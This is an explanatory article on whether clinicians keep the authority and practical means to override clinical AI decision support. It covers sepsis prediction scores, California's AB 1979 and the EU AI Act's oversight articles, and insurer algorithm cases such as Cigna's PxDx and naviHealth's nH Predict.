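# Keeping clinicians' authority to override AI and their independent judgement

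## Clinical decision support and who answers for the decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use it in decisions about diagnosis, treatment and payment, and much of the newer software relies on artificial intelligence. A licensed professional usually still makes the clinical decision and signs for it. An override is a decision that goes against the software's recommendation, and authority to override is the recognised power to make that decision without first getting permission. Independent judgement is a conclusion that the clinician reached by weighing the evidence about the patient, and could have reached regardless of what the software displayed. A doctor may have full authority to override the software and still have stopped forming independent judgements.

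Government agencies often use the term CDS more broadly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's page *Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* applies it to order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a condition) and dashboards that summarise a patient's record. The narrower sense suits the problem of override better, because a dashboard gives the clinician no conclusion to reject.

### Three kinds of tool

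A drug alert works from written rules. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record. If the patient already takes the blood thinner warfarin and the doctor orders an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, a warning appears. Anyone who looks up the rule can see why. Alerts also cover allergies, unusual doses, duplicate orders and laboratory results that make a drug risky. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that prescribing improved in 58 of them. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Prescribing improved in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with other designs. Most studies fell short on quality, and most did not report what happened to patients.

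A predictive score comes from a statistical model that developers fit to past patients' records and that is then applied to a current patient's data, so there is no rule behind it for a clinician to look up. One widely used model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each emergency and hospitalised patient, and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using it.

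Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At each site they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the encounters above it turned out to be sepsis, so a doctor who decides that a flagged patient does not have sepsis will be right most of the time. The other 40% of sepsis cases did not cross the threshold before sepsis set in, so the doctor would have had no alert to override. The threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a score of 30 would flag a patient at the first site but not at the second.

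Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, has a language-model assistant inside its patient record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a version in which the clinician clicked a button and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the notes, symptoms and vital signs to suggest possible diagnoses, further tests and treatments. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a version that generated advice automatically while clinicians wrote their notes and showed a red alert when the model rated something in the notes as incorrect or harmful. The users were clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, who could accept, modify or disregard the advice.

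In a sample of 1,000 encounters with red alerts, the officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians can override this kind of tool in part, for example by ordering the suggested test but not the suggested drug. The trial covered 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officer did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

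### How many physicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of US physicians, has surveyed doctors about AI since 2023. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted between 15 January and 2 February, physicians marked which of 17 listed uses of AI they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% marked at least one, 9% were uncertain which of these tools their practice offers, and 19% reported none.

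The 81% figure includes physicians who were uncertain as well as those who use AI, and the survey labels the total "any awareness or use". The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* nonetheless gives 81% as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, and trade reports have repeated it. The share who actually use AI is 72%, still nearly double the 38% in 2023, although the AMA has lengthened its list of uses since then.

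Few of these uses are decision support in the narrow sense. The most common is summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Assistive diagnosis is at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. The answers are also self-reported, so they can include only what physicians know they use, and a doctor may well not think of a sepsis score that runs in the background of the hospital's record system.

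### From suggestion to automatic order

A clinician's freedom to decide depends more on how the hospital uses a tool's output than on what the tool computes. The same prediction can appear in a tab that someone has to open, or it can trigger an order.

| Form of the output | If the clinician does nothing | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|
| Information on request | No output appears | Deciding against the answer |
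| Unprompted suggestion | The clinician's own plan goes ahead | Rejecting or ignoring the suggestion |
| Preselected default | The software's choice goes ahead | Noticing the choice and changing it |
| Soft stop | The clinician's order waits | Dismissing the alert |
| Hard stop | The clinician's order stays blocked | An outside route, such as a call to a pharmacist, if one exists |
| Order placed automatically | The software's order stands | Cancelling it in time |

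Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft stop as an alert that usually needs only an acknowledgement, and a hard stop as one that blocks the user either entirely or until they take a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. However, *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for an alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which many hospitals would call a soft stop.

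A hard stop with no way round it prevents doctors from acting on their disagreement, even when the block is a mistake. In one trial that Bell and colleagues reviewed, a near-hard stop delayed an antibiotic that patients needed. If a doctor only has to consult a pharmacist to get past the stop, the decision is still the doctor's, but a doctor who needs the pharmacist's agreement has no authority to override, even if the pharmacist agrees nearly every time.

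Defaults raise a different difficulty because inaction counts as agreement. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Each week, an algorithm based on clinical guidelines identified patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. At about half the clinics, the patient's oncology clinician received a message announcing a referral and could opt out by replying with a reason. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

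Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients, and 44% of the patients in those clinics completed a palliative care visit, against 8% elsewhere. It is unclear how much of this difference came from the default referral, because the clinics also gained a message naming the patient and a nurse to make the call. Some of the 265 referrals may also have stood because the clinician never opened the message, rather than because the clinician agreed. An opt-out therefore differs from a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The Tennessee patients could still decline, and 99 of the 265 did not take up the offer.

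When software places an order by itself, the clinician can only cancel it afterwards. That may be enough for a blood test scheduled for tomorrow, but not for a drug that a nurse has already given.

### Who controls what

A licence is the state's permission to practise a health profession. Scope of practice is the services that the law allows the holder of a particular licence to provide, so a nurse and a surgeon can have different powers to act on the same alert. The standard of care is the care that a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would give in the same circumstances, and courts use it to judge alleged negligence.

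The clinician controls the decision about the individual patient and answers for it to the patient, the employer, the courts and the licensing board. The profession's leaders want to keep this arrangement. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) predicts that technology will process more of the information, and holds physicians responsible for balancing the risks and fitting the decision to the patient. In the United States, state licensing boards grant medical licences and can restrict or withdraw them. A board can discipline a doctor who followed a bad recommendation, but it has no such power over the company that sold the software, because the company holds no medical licence.

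The employer controls most of the conditions around the decision, including which tool to buy, where to set its threshold, whether an alert interrupts, and how long an appointment lasts. A hospital, practice or insurer that puts a tool into use is its deployer, and deployers do not always check the tools they buy. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. The developer controls the model, the data behind it and how much of its reasoning the clinician can see.

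*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* describes three parties who may have to answer when an AI recommendation harms a patient. The physician may be responsible as the final decision maker, whose job includes verifying the output. The health organisation may be responsible if it deployed an untested tool, trained staff badly or failed to supervise, and the developer may be responsible if the system was flawed. The article finds that guidance on how to divide responsibility fairly among them is still lacking.

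The insurer controls payment and answers to its members and insurance regulators for its coverage decisions. It does not treat the patient, but its refusal to pay can end a treatment plan as surely as a hard stop. Insurers also use their own software, which a doctor in the clinic cannot override. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2026 the AMA's delegates opposed substituting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI for physician review in coverage decisions.

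The regulator controls the terms on which a tool reaches the market. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which first asks whether the software is a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a tool falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The fourth condition writes into law the assumption that clinicians are able to do this review.

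Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, doubts that clinicians are prepared to oversee medical AI. Some oversight can happen centrally, at the FDA or at national accreditation laboratories, and some at the hospital, but a large share still falls to the individual clinician. Price cites a growing body of research showing that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared for this role.

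### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, gives an ordinary example. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful procedures. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the flag was right, overriding it delays treatment of the cancer, and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

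Neither the endocrinologist nor the software deserves automatic trust. *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* explains that thyroid nodules are common and mostly benign, which favours the endocrinologist. But readings of thyroid ultrasound vary between examiners and depend heavily on their experience, which leads to needless biopsies and operations. Better software could help. The tool in the example would fall under FDA oversight because it analyses an image; the FDA classes software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as a device. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that risk scores in emergency departments and general-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated.

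The endocrinologist's authority to override the flag depends on the law, the terms of employment and whether the hospital requires a second signature to close the case without a biopsy. Even a doctor with the legal right to disagree may find it hard to do so in practice if the appointment has four minutes left, the features that led to the flag aren't shown, and the biopsy request is already filled in on the screen.

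The endocrinologist may also face consequences for overriding the AI. A hospital can permit overrides and still count them against a doctor at the next performance review, and a court may later ask why the doctor dismissed a warning that proved correct. The *BMJ* article argues more broadly that relying on a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

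It can also be unclear whether the judgement is still the endocrinologist's own. In the example, the endocrinologist disagrees with the flag. Suppose instead that the screen showed "highly suspicious" before the endocrinologist had looked closely at the image, and that the nodule then seemed suspicious to them too. They may have weighed the image and found the flag correct, or the flag may have made the nodule look suspicious to them. The patient's record would show the same biopsy order in both cases.

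## What authority to override means in law

Authority to override must rest on a rule. The endocrinologist in the thyroid example may reject the flag without anyone else's agreement only if a statute, hospital policy or employment contract recognises that power. A doctor who gets past an alert by entering a false reason has only found a workaround, which the hospital can close at any time. The authority is also limited to the clinician's scope of practice, so a nurse who may not prescribe cannot replace the software's choice of drug.

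### What it is confused with

A clinician can have a duty to review an AI system's output without any power to change the result, as when a hospital asks a doctor to read and comment on risk scores that a central team then acts on. Conversely, a doctor may be free to reject every suggestion but have no obligation to read any of them.

A formal sign-off puts an output into effect and records who is responsible for it. Some systems let the clinician approve a recommendation or send it back, but not replace it with a different decision. Refusing to sign in such a system delays the software's plan but does not put the clinician's own plan in its place, so the person recorded as responsible may have had no real alternative.

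The right not to use a tool is separate from the authority to override it, because it applies before there is any output. A radiology department may require its doctors to run an AI tool on every mammogram but still leave the reading to them. Those doctors have authority to override the tool but no right not to use it. A clinic could also make a tool optional but require anyone who uses it to follow the result.

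A clinician can have the authority to override AI without being protected from consequences such as a poor performance review or a lawsuit. Many clinicians would hesitate to use the authority without that protection. The proposed federal Right to Override Act deals largely with what happens after an override.

### How California's AB 1979 changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1979, a law on AI in health care, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote the bill and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. One part extends medical confidentiality rules to health chatbots. The other concerns clinical decision support, and the legislature rewrote it repeatedly in six months. The drafts and committee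 analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that almost every revision reduced the main duty on hospitals and practices.

| Draft (2026) | Main duty on hospitals and practices | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Not to use AI for any activity that requires professional judgement | |
| 9 April | Not to use AI to replace professional judgement | The ban on AI that only assists |
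| 23 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on CDS output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving one | The ban on the tools themselves |
| June | The same, except that the professional need only retain the ability to exercise that judgement | The requirement that anyone actually exercise it |
| 2 July | To take reasonable steps so that the professional retains that ability | The guarantee of a result, and the rule against relying solely on CDS |
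| 20 August | The same | The enforcement provisions aimed at hospitals |

The March draft covered "any activity requiring" judgement, which would have outlawed most of the tools it was meant to govern, since decision support exists to inform such activities. Opponents still objected after that phrase was replaced with "to replace". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans called the new wording vague and predicted that it would effectively ban AI in health care. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, pointed out in their *Bill Analysis* (2026) that the bill never defined professional judgement, so practitioners might avoid useful tools because they could not tell which uses were lawful.

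The 23 April draft regulated decisions instead of tools, and the hospitals then objected to the word "ensure". In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) argued that the bill would make the hospital legally responsible for something only the individual practitioner can do or fail to do. Farouk also complained that the draft defined a clinical decision broadly enough to include an alert in the patient record, a deterioration score or a discharge summary.

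The objection to "ensure" is partly right. A hospital cannot observe a doctor's reasoning but can influence it, for example by deciding whether the software shows its answer before or after the doctor records their own. A duty to take reasonable steps matches a hospital's control more closely than a duty to guarantee the result, although it leaves open which steps are reasonable.

The California Hospital Association accepted the compromise, and its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists its final position on the amended bill as neutral. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) shows that the board, which regulates the state's doctors, was also neutral on the July text. Scripps Health, the trade group TechNet, the state's dental and radiological associations, and AdvaMed, which represents makers of medical technology, were still opposed in late August. AdvaMed argued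 that the definition of decision support could cover glucose monitors and imaging devices that the FDA already regulates.

The June change drew less attention than the argument over "ensure", but it matters more for independent judgement. The April wording required professionals to exercise judgement, while the final wording requires only that they be able to, so a hospital can comply even if its doctors accept every recommendation they see. Evidence that Bonta cited in support of the bill suggests that this is too little. In a 2023 experiment, clinicians diagnosing patients from chest X-rays were free to reject a model's answers but often did not. They were right 73% of the time unaided and 62% of the time with help from the model, which was systematically biased.

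The rewriting also extended the protection to more of the clinician's work. The Nurses Association had argued for a "human in command", meaning that the licensed professional makes the decision, and had opposed having AI do the substantive work and a clinician sign it off. Yet the April draft protected judgement only when the professional was "reviewing and approving" a decision based on the software's output, which is the role the nurses objected to. The final text covers the professional's care of the patient whenever CDS output informs it, including the examination and the choice of tests as well as the approval at the end.

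Some descriptions of the law still reflect earlier drafts, whose main duty went further than the current one. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, states that hospitals must take reasonable steps to see that a provider "exercises" independent judgement. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents the bill as ensuring that AI cannot replace clinical judgement.

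The clinical part of the statute also never uses the word "override", so a clinician would have to argue that the ability to exercise judgement in a patient's care includes the power to act on that judgement. That is the natural reading, because a judgement that cannot affect treatment is hardly exercised in the patient's care. On this reading, a hard stop that clinicians cannot bypass would be difficult to defend.

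### Prohibitions, exemptions and enforcement

Besides its main duty, AB 1979 contains two prohibitions that have no "reasonable steps" qualifier. A hospital or practice may not use AI to perform independently a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. A July draft added the first prohibition and dropped the rule against relying solely on CDS, part of which the new prohibition still covers. A hospital breaks the law if its software diagnoses and treats patients with no clinician involved, but it is much less clear whether it does so when a clinician is involved and defers completely to the software.

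The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders and notices that a record has changed. It also lets trainees use AI tools in a supervised course of study. The definition of decision support excludes booking, payment processing and patient education materials, provided that the software's part in them does not require a licence.

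The law also has a less obvious gap because it covers only AI systems, which California defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A traditional drug alert applies a rule that somebody wrote, so it may well fall outside the main duty. A hospital could then face a legal question under this statute over a predictive score that a doctor can dismiss with a click, but not over a rule-based hard stop that the doctor cannot pass.

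Enforcement is the law's weakest part. The June draft would have made a violation by a hospital or clinic a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both. It also included civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The legislature removed these provisions in July and August and moved the section from the Health and Safety Code to the Business and Professions Code. That leaves discipline by the medical boards for physicians who violate the section, and court orders that licensing boards can seek when a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

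Hospitals had complained that they would be held responsible for what clinicians do. The final law still places the duty on the institution, but it names only physicians for discipline, and they often have no say in how the hospital sets up its software. Hospitals are not necessarily immune, because the law preserves any other remedy that boards and enforcement agencies already have. A prosecutor might also try to use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. No one can yet tell how often the boards will act. They told the legislature that they expected more complaints but could not estimate how many, because they lacked data on how often violations involving AI occur.

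### The European Union's Articles 14 and 26

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, uses the word "override" in Article 14, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most clinical decision support falls into that class, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 mainly binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must supply the system in a form that lets its assigned overseers understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output. Two further clauses in paragraph 4 of the article concern control.

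Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these options separately, but they suit different circumstances. A doctor can leave the ultrasound tool switched off for one patient. If the tool has already run, the doctor can disregard the flag and carry on as though it had not appeared, or override it by recording the opposite conclusion. The doctor can reverse an output that has already taken effect, such as an order the software placed by itself.

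Point (e) concerns the system as a whole. The overseer must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This matters most for software that acts continuously. If a program adjusts a patient's drug infusion, rejecting one adjustment does little good when another follows a minute later. A sudden stop could also be dangerous, which is why the system must halt in a safe state. Halting a hospital-wide sepsis score would silence the alerts for every patient, so a hospital has good reason to let all ward doctors reject individual alerts but not let each of them halt the system.

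These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers some discretion. Article 14 governs how the product is built and gives no power to a particular clinician, so a hospital could buy software with a good override function and forbid its junior doctors to use it.

Article 26 closes part of that gap by placing duties on deployers. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the developer's instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the developer if it may present a risk. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a hospital might name the head of radiology as overseer instead of the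 radiologist reading the scan. AB 1979 defines the power more vaguely and has much weaker penalties, but it gives the protection to whichever professional is caring for the patient.

These European duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. The same provisional agreement would move the date for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that triage emergency patients, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, would stop both articles from applying directly to medical devices and leave human oversight to the law on devices.

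### Laws on insurers' reviewers

AB 1979 imposes its duty on care providers, so it does not cover an insurer's refusal to pay. Several states have separate laws under which only a human may deny payment, though they generally let software approve it.

According to CalMatters, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires an insurer's AI to work from the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and forbids it to replace the provider's decision-making. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, bars those who review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read strictly, "partly" would rule out even a denial that an AI recommends and a doctor then confirms. The law still allows AI for administrative support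 and fraud detection.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The April draft of AB 1979 similarly combines a requirement to exercise judgement with a rule against sole reliance. Washington's SB 5395 has a similar rule against relying solely on AI to deny or delay care, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

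The stricter wording is easier to defend for insurance denials. A denial is a distinct event with a date and a named reviewer, whereas judgement in ordinary care is spread over many small decisions. An unnecessary human review takes some of the insurer's time, but a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. None of these laws gives the treating doctor authority to override the insurer. The reviewer they protect works for the insurer, and a treating doctor who disagrees still has to appeal.

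### Three hard cases

Suppose a physician approves a queue of 60 AI recommendations on repeat prescriptions with one click. If the physician could have opened and changed any of them without asking anyone, the physician had authority to override all 60. The physician also signed off on all of them, but reviewed none and so exercised no independent judgement. The April draft of AB 1979 would have covered this case, because the 60 decisions rested solely on the software's output. Under the final law, compliance depends on whether the clinic took reasonable steps to preserve the physician's ability to judge. A clinic that allots two minutes to the queue has arguably not done so.

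A prosecutor or licensing board could also argue that the software performed a licensed function independently and that the click was a formality. The statute does not define "independently", so the outcome is hard to predict. Arizona's law is clearer for insurers, because a medical director who denied 60 claims at once would not have reviewed each one individually.

Suppose a sepsis alert on a ward starts a standard set of steps, including a blood test, and a nurse thinks the alert is mistaken. If hospital policy requires a supervisor's permission to skip the steps, the nurse has no authority to override, just like a doctor who needs a pharmacist's agreement to get past a hard stop. The nurse would have that authority if the policy only required informing the supervisor afterwards.

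Hospitals have hierarchies for good reasons, and not every permission rule restricts overriding software. A useful test is whether the nurse would need the same permission if the software had made no recommendation. If skipping the blood test always requires a physician's order, the limit comes from the nurse's scope of practice. If the nurse could normally decide alone and needs permission only to depart from the alert, the hospital has ranked the software's output above the nurse's judgement.

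AB 1979 protects nurses as well as doctors, but it does not settle this case. The hospital could reply that the nurse can still form a judgement and take it to a supervisor. The vetoed AB 2575 would have addressed the issue more directly. The California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes a required notice that workers in direct patient care are authorised to override AI. In Europe, the hospital might designate the supervisor as the overseer.

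Finally, suppose a clinic gives an unlicensed medical assistant a tablet that analyses patients' spoken symptoms and shows who can go home. The assistant may refuse to follow the tablet, as anyone may refuse to do something that seems dangerous. But deciding whether chest pain needs urgent care is a medical judgement, and the Medical Board of California notes that under state law only a licensed human may practise medicine. The assistant has no clinical authority to replace the software's decision, so nobody in the room can override it, even if the tablet has an override button.

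AB 1979 therefore prohibits the arrangement itself. Whether a use is prohibited depends on the task. The same tablet may remind the assistant to take a blood pressure reading if the law lets unlicensed staff take one. The prohibition applies no matter how accurate the software is, even if a clinic cannot find a doctor to hire.

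## What a clinician needs to override in practice

A legal right to override software is of little use to a clinician who cannot tell when the software is wrong or has no time to check. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, set four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician must understand the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able to step in. Yu (2026) lists the original terms in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, and they seem slightly broader. The second, "cognitive space", suggests attention as well as time, and the fourth, "intervention effectiveness", suggests that stepping in has to change what happens to the patient.

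A clinician needs all four at once. A doctor who knows the tool well, has half an hour free and is allowed to overrule it still cannot stop a drug that a nurse gave ten minutes ago. Clinicians control little of this, because the developer and the hospital decide most of it before the patient arrives.

### Knowledge of the system

Clinicians need to know which patients a model suits, what information it uses and how often it is wrong, but not how to build one. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for health data and software, asks developers to disclose the source of the training data, the intended use and the known risks. It also wants models labelled like drugs, with indications and contraindications.

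The most useful fact for a doctor deciding whether to override an AI tool is its accuracy in their own hospital. Wong and colleagues found that most patients flagged by the Epic sepsis model did not have sepsis. A doctor who knows this will probably examine the patient before treating, while one who assumes that most alerts are right may start antibiotics at once. The hospital has to measure the tool's accuracy itself, because the figure depends on its patients and the threshold it picks, and the developer cannot supply it for a new site.

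This knowledge also goes out of date, because a training session at launch will not help clinicians with a new version eight months later. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that clinicians cannot inspect the training data, change an update or detect on their own that a model's accuracy has drifted.

### Time to check

The employer sets how much time clinicians have through staffing and appointment lengths, and also decides how much of that time the software takes up. Suppose a hospital doctor works a 12-hour shift, and patients, notes, phone calls, handover and meals take 11 hours. That leaves one hour for checking software.

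| Output (invented numbers) | Per shift | Minutes to check each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Alerts that a patient is getting worse | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Suggested diagnoses and tests | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| All outputs | 60 | | 132 |

The doctor can either check less than half of this properly or give every output one minute. The hospital could close the 72-minute gap, which the doctor cannot do by being more diligent. It could remove 30 drug alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reason, raise the threshold for deterioration alerts so that only six appear, and show the relevant test results beside each of those six, which would cut each check from five minutes to three. The total would then fall to exactly 60 minutes, but the higher threshold would miss some patients who are getting worse.

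Even this budget covers only the checking, and an override also brings paperwork and explanations, as in Toro-Tobon and colleagues' thyroid example. If eight overrides in a shift each take five extra minutes, the doctor is 40 minutes short again. Accepting the output is quicker, so a doctor who is running late has a reason to accept it even when in doubt.

Insurers' reviewers have worked with far less time than this. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the US insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported that, according to internal spreadsheets, Cigna's doctors had denied 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This is an average over claims that doctors could deny in bulk, much as the physician approves 60 repeat prescriptions with one click. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system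 told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment to physicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. That may well be true of claims whose codes match, but the dispute is about the claims that the doctors denied. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company broke state rules by failing to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. The spreadsheets show how quickly the claims were reviewed, but not how many of the denials were wrong.

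Cigna also timed reviews that doctors did one by one. A ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US physicians' group that supports national health insurance, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job".

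### Authority under pressure

An employer can make a clinician's formal authority unusable without removing it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance version of the US public programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT show that in 2022 the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 narrowed the target to 1%, according to Ars Technica. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

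Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, described a patient named Walter for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate and asserted that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Two days later, she received a denial of payment. For a stay of that length, 1% is about four hours. The 1% target applied overall, so a case manager could perhaps offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one, but that is no basis for deciding when either patient should go home. Walter's insurer declined to answer STAT's questions about its use of the algorithm.

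UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told reporters that the nH Predict algorithm was "merely a guide", according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023 alleges that the companies used it to deny claims systematically. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth said the suit has no merit and denied using nH Predict for coverage decisions, which it said it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

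The company's denial and the documented target can both be accurate, because the software doesn't have to decide anything if staff must match its number anyway. Insurers have a legitimate interest in avoiding needlessly long stays and in treating similar patients alike. But people recover at different speeds, and even a very good forecast will miss many individual patients by more than 1%. A target that tight rewards staff for agreeing with the forecast, whether or not the patient is ready to leave. Internal review by physicians did not reliably help either. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

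Hospital staff can face a less visible form of the same problem. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which examines the discharge of newborn babies, found that staff who recognised, recorded or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain any control over the final decision. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports a survey by the union National Nurses United in which many members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments of their patients. The union campaigns against how hospitals have deployed AI, so its survey is weak evidence of how often the assessments are wrong. It does show that nurses sometimes disagree with the AI, but their disagreement protects a patient only if they can act on it or reach someone who can.

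A required signature also does not show that the reviewer had real control. According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, real control depends on the reviewer's competence and independence as well as on the four conditions.

### Designing an override

The fourth condition, practical ability to intervene, depends on details of design. The override control should be on the same screen as the output, and whoever sees the output should be able to use it. If a nurse receives the sepsis alert but only a doctor's login can dismiss it, the nurse has to find a doctor while the standard steps go ahead.

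Accepting and overriding should also take about the same number of actions. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes four clicks and a typed explanation, some clinicians will accept for reasons unrelated to the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease, with the order already ticked. Primary care doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed from it. The study attributes this to doctors accepting the advice and then changing their minds, although some may never have meant to place the order. One patient wrote that their medication list included losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, and the doctor replied that ordering it may have been a misunderstanding. A separate signature gives the doctor a second chance to notice a preselected order.

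Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert can help the hospital fix a bad alert. Doctors overrode the kidney alert more than half the time, and most often said that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Doctors who gave these reasons were postponing the decision, so a system that counts every override as disagreement would misclassify their overrides. A short list of reasons with a "not yet" option would distinguish postponement from disagreement. In an emergency, the clinician should be able to act first and give the reason later. Clinicians will choose their words defensively if they expect the hospital to use their reasons against them.

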